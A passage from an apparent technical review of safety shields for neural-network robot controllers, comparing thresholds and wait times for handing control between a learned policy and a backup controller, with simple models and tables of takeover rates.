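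In the plotted normal run, the caps had no effect because the network never commanded more than 1 m/s. The researchers then simulated an attack that doubled the network's output. At up to 2 m/s, the rover weaved between the walls even on the straight part of the corridor, and the caps came on repeatedly. They think the rover weaved because the network had never trained at that speed. The rover still reached the end without a safety stop.

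This rover uses two return rules, one for each level of danger. The speed caps seem to lift as soon as the rover leaves a zone, so control can return within one 0.1 s cycle, while a full stop leads to a lock-out. Chattering between speed caps is a minor problem because the network keeps steering, but chattering between full stops would end the mission. The researchers deliberately kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the narrow corridor.

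### Whether the width of the band matters

Jäger and colleagues came closest to measuring band width when they varied α, the fraction of the ellipse within which control returns. With the ten-step check, changing α altered the robot's average distance from the path under the backup by at most 0.07 m. But the three values of α they tested moved the boundary very little, and they did not count handovers.

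Nesti and colleagues used a much wider band on their pendulum, which must come within about 32% of the distance to the edge before the network resumes control. They published a plot of only one run, in which someone pushed the pole, the backup steadied it and the network took over again. They give no handover counts for other thresholds.

Phan and colleagues say their systems were not very sensitive to the exact horizon T or distance margin, but they don't list the values they tried or say which results they compared. These settings may therefore still have affected the number of handovers.

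In a simple model, a wider band between the takeover and return thresholds could change the number of handovers without changing overall performance much. Let V measure how far the machine is from its target, as a Lyapunov function does. The backup takes over when V reaches a limit c, and the policy regains control when V falls to αc. Suppose V shrinks exponentially at rate λ under the backup and, in the worst case, grows exponentially at rate g under a faulty policy. The backup's turn then lasts ln(1/α)/λ seconds and the policy's turn ln(1/α)/g seconds. The table uses λ = 0.5 and g = 0.2 per second.

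| α | Policy's turn | Backup's turn | Policy's share of the time | Takeovers per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 s | 0.4 s | 71% | 38 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 s | 1.4 s | 71% | 12 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 s | 4.6 s | 71% | 4 |

The policy's share of time in control doesn't depend on α because a wider band lengthens both controllers' turns in the same proportion. An experimenter who measured only speed or this share would conclude that the band hardly matters, even as takeovers fell by 90%. This may explain Phan and colleagues' remark, though they don't report enough to confirm it.

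The model fails for very small values of α because noise and disturbances keep a real machine from settling perfectly, so V never falls below some minimum. If αc is below that minimum, control never returns to the policy. Near the minimum, each reduction in α adds a lot of backup time and little policy time, because the machine has almost stopped moving towards its target.

### Choosing a band or a wait

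A band and a wait suit different problems. The width of the band should depend on sensor noise and how many handovers the designers can accept, while the length of the wait should depend on how long temporary faults last.

We can estimate the effects of waiting too long or too briefly by using the earlier assumption that faults last 3 s on average and are equally likely to end at any moment. We also assume that a policy that is still faulty loses control again almost at once. If every backup turn lasts W seconds, a fault causes 1/(1 − e^(−W/3)) takeovers on average. The last column shows the additional backup time per handover avoided, compared with the row above.

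| Length of each backup turn | Takeovers per fault | Backup time per fault | Extra backup time per handover avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 3.5 | 3.5 s | |
| 2.5 s | 1.8 | 4.4 s | 0.5 s |
| 6 s | 1.2 | 6.9 s | 4 s |
| 12.45 s | 1.02 | 12.6 s | 41 s |

Lengthening the backup's turn from 1 s to 2.5 s halves the number of takeovers for less than a second of extra backup time. Going from 2.5 s to 6 s is worthwhile if designers would accept 4 s under the backup to avoid one handover. Going to 12.45 s is worthwhile only if they would accept about 41 s.

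The slower the backup, the more each second under it delays arrival. Based on the measured speeds, each second under the backup delayed Desai and colleagues' drone by 0.58 s and the 2025 delivery robot by 0.33 s. For that robot, using 41 s of backup time to avoid one handover would mean arriving 13 s later. That is too long a delay if the handover is only a smooth change of steering, but it might be reasonable for a machine whose rescues sometimes fail, since every handover avoided is one rescue fewer.

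The average fault length is the number designers are least likely to know. Jäger and colleagues chose the faults they injected, so their trials don't measure how long a network's own mistakes last. A deployed machine could measure this by running the policy in shadow mode during each takeover and recording when its commands become safe again. If most faults ended within a second, the ellipse check alone would be enough. If many lasted ten seconds or more, even a 6 s wait would often return control too early.
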